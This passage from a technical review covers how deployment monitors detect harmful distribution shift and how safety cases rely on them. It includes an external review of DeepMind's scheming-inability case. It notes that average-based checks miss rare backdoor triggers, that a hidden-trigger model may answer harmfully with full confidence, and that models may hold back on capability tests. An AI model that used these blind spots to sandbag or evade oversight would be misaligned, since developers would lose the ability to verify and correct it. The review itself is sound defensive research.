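A monitor that measures only the size of a shift in inputs can't distinguish a shift that raises the error rate from one that lowers it. Suppose 20% of inputs are contract questions, and the model gets 40% of those wrong and 2.5% of everything else. The overall error rate is 10%. It rises to 17.5% if contract questions grow to 40% of inputs and falls to 2.5% if they disappear, though their share changes by 20 percentage points in both cases.

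A developer with graded answers in the reference set can sometimes do better by estimating w and reweighting the old results. In the example, the developer needs only the two error rates and the new share of contract questions. But reweighting works only if the reference set includes every kind of input that occurs in deployment. An input that engages untested computation may have no counterpart in the reference set, so there would be no old results to reweight.

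If the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, a monitor that doesn't use labels can't detect the change. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this by shuffling the labels in ten datasets, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, their detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. In the tenth, the sampling had slightly changed the inputs, and the detector responded to that change.

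Their detector fine-tunes the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while still answering a small labelled reference sample correctly. On familiar data, these two aims conflict, so loss on the labelled sample stays high. On shifted data they conflict less, and an unusually low loss triggers an alarm. The team then added a second signal, a fall in the model's confidence, and raised an alarm only when both signals appeared. They tested the combination on seven benign shifts and eight harmful ones, counting a shift as benign if accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 percentage points.

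| Alarm rule | Silent on benign shifts | Fired on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning test alone | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fall in confidence alone | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Both must fire | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Adding the second signal therefore removed most of the false alarms on benign shifts, while detecting slightly fewer harmful ones. The middle row, which averages the results for individual datasets, suggests that most of the benefit came from confidence. The fall in confidence alone detected far more harmful shifts than the combination and raised only slightly more false alarms on benign ones.

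However, confidence is an unreliable basis for a safety claim. On a bank's marketing data, the model became less confident even though the shift was benign, so using confidence as a second signal removed none of the false alarms. Overconfidence is more dangerous because it would suppress true alarms, and a language model with a hidden trigger may well produce its harmful answer with complete confidence.

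### Tests aimed at harm

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced the Detectron, a test that tries to detect harmful change directly. The fine-tuning test above builds on it. The Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the original data and disagree with it on a new batch. If the original data firmly determine the answers in the new batch, the new classifiers can't disagree without losing accuracy on familiar inputs. When they disagree easily, it means the training data didn't firmly determine those answers, so the deployed model's predictions there are unreliable.

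The method prioritizes agreement on the training examples by giving each disagreement on a new batch of m inputs a weight of 1/(m + 1). Disagreeing on the whole batch is then worth less than agreeing on one more training example. The method trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the inputs that the previous ones still agreed about. The test flags the new batch if the final disagreement rate exceeds 95% of the rates from repeated runs on fresh batches of the original data.

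This test needs little deployment data. With ten tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, it detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best older method. It detected a subtler shift, between two sets of everyday photographs, 37% of the time with ten images and 83% with 50. A version based on the entropy of the classifiers' predictions reached 92% with 50 images.

All three shifts in the main experiments lowered the model's accuracy, so the results don't show how often the Detectron flags harmless ones. Disagreement shows only that another answer was possible, and the deployed model's answer may still be right. To apply the method to a chatbot, a developer would have to fine-tune copies of a large model and decide when two differently worded answers disagree.

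#### Putting the burden of proof on the model

Most shift tests assume that nothing has changed, so a small sample tends to produce a reassuring result simply because it contains too little evidence to detect a shift. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) presents a test for classifiers that instead assumes accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. The test returns "suitable" only if the data contradict this assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A safety claim needs this kind of test, because a lack of data then counts against the claim.

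The filter learns from labelled examples to estimate whether each prediction is right, using twelve signals from the model's output, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the top two scores. It then averages its estimates over the test data and over the user's data, and compares the two averages.

Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on the test data and 88% on the user's data, and the developer accepts a drop of up to 5 percentage points. With 1,000 inputs in each sample and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the estimates, the difference has a standard error of 0.9 points. The estimate for the user's data is 3 points above the 85% limit, so the filter returns "suitable". With 50 inputs in each sample, the standard error is 4 points and the result is inconclusive.

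In nearly 29,000 experiments on classifying land use from satellite images, the filter never called a model suitable when its accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. But its guarantee depends on the estimates being accurate for the user's data, which the developer can't check without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample and correcting the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user

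Here, m is the original margin and each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. If the filter overstates accuracy on the user's data by 6 points and estimates it correctly on the test data, the margin changes from 5 to −1. The model would then need an estimated accuracy above 91%, so the 88% in the example would no longer pass.

The filter evaluates average accuracy and relies on the assumption that users supply representative data in good faith. An attacker who sends a rare trigger violates that assumption and would barely change the average.

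#### Monitoring with a few labels

A developer who can label some of the traffic no longer has to infer harm from shift. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of trusted labels with many labels from a model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

failure rate = G_all + (H_checked − G_checked)

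where G_all is the share of unchecked conversations that a grading model marks as failures. H_checked and G_checked are the shares that people and the grading model mark as failures in a smaller set that both have graded. If the grader marks 2% of 10,000 conversations, and people find failures in 3% of the checked set where the grader finds 1.5%, the estimate is 3.5%. The correction removes the grader's bias on average, however poor the grader is.

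The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the average failure rate since launch exceeds an upper limit on the reference rate plus a tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the reference rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the developer chooses. Methods without labels can offer a similar guarantee only by assuming that the model's confidence is well calibrated, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult to validate.

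This gives more direct evidence about behaviour than any other method here, but averaging the failure rate since launch delays the alarm. If the rate is 1% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 5%, the average takes another 17 weeks to exceed 2%, even with perfect measurement. Small labelled samples also miss rare failures, though a detector can help by selecting unusual conversations for extra checks.

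### How this fits into a safety case

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an inference from tests to deployment must meet three conditions. The test must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance (statistical sufficiency). Its inputs must represent those in deployment (distributional validity). The model's good behaviour must also extend beyond the prompts in the test (structural generalisation).

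A large evaluation isn't enough to establish that a model will rarely fail in deployment. Suppose all failures occur on one kind of input, which is very rare in the evaluation but makes up nearly all deployment traffic. The evaluation could contain no failures while the deployed model fails almost every time. Any upper bound on the deployment failure rate therefore needs an assumption that links the two sets of inputs.

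Input tests and internal signals can both check that assumption, but they are better at refuting it than at confirming it, because confirmation depends on their detecting nothing. Structural generalisation is even harder to confirm. If a paraphrased request engages the same verified refusal mechanism as the original, that is some evidence that the model responds to the request's meaning. Similar activations alone would be much weaker evidence.

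Published results rarely include enough information to assess such claims. The paper on red-team evaluations examined nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a complete safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

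They found that the case relied heavily on behavioural tests, and asked how strongly the results supported a claim of inability. That is harder to judge than whether the model passed or failed, because a model can fail a task when the prompt doesn't engage the relevant ability or when the model holds back. If researchers already know which features the ability uses, internal signals could help identify cases where the prompt didn't engage it. These signals can't prove that an ability is absent, because no inventory of features or mechanisms is known to be complete.

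The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither accident involved concealment, since an ordinary mistake can cause great damage when a system has enough access. A detector aimed only at signs of scheming could miss similar accidents.

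Other criticisms concern what a safety case should specify before anyone relies on a detector. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory and the software around it. A reference set recorded without those parts would not cover a system that has them. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

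Finally, the review recommends that a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Checking for such behaviour is probably the best use for a detector at present. The developer could commit to suspend the claim if, for instance, more than 0.1% of conversations activated a listed set of untested features, and to restore it only after testing the model on those conversations. The commitment would be useful even if the detector missed some mechanisms, provided nobody treated a lack of alerts as proof of safety.

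### Matching claims to evidence

A developer should make only the claim that the evidence supports. The table assumes that the samples represent the traffic and that the developer has measured the false alarm rate on live data.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can input tests supply it? | Can internal signals supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The inputs changed** | A significant difference between reference and deployment inputs | Yes, if the representation captures the difference | Yes, if the model's weights are the same and the difference reaches the measured activations |
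| **The computation changed** | A difference in a chosen internal measure, and an intervention showing that it affects the output | No, though a change in the inputs is a reason to look | Yes for the measured part of the model; silence counts only in proportion to power |
| **Behaviour worsened** | Graded answers from deployment, compared with the evaluation | No, though they can show which topics to grade | No, though they can help to select conversations for grading |
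| **The evaluation still applies** | An unchanged system, a low limit on untested computation, and graded answers showing that failures remain rare | They can refute it by finding inputs the evaluation left out, but can't establish it | They can refute it by finding untested mechanisms that affect the answers, but can't establish it |
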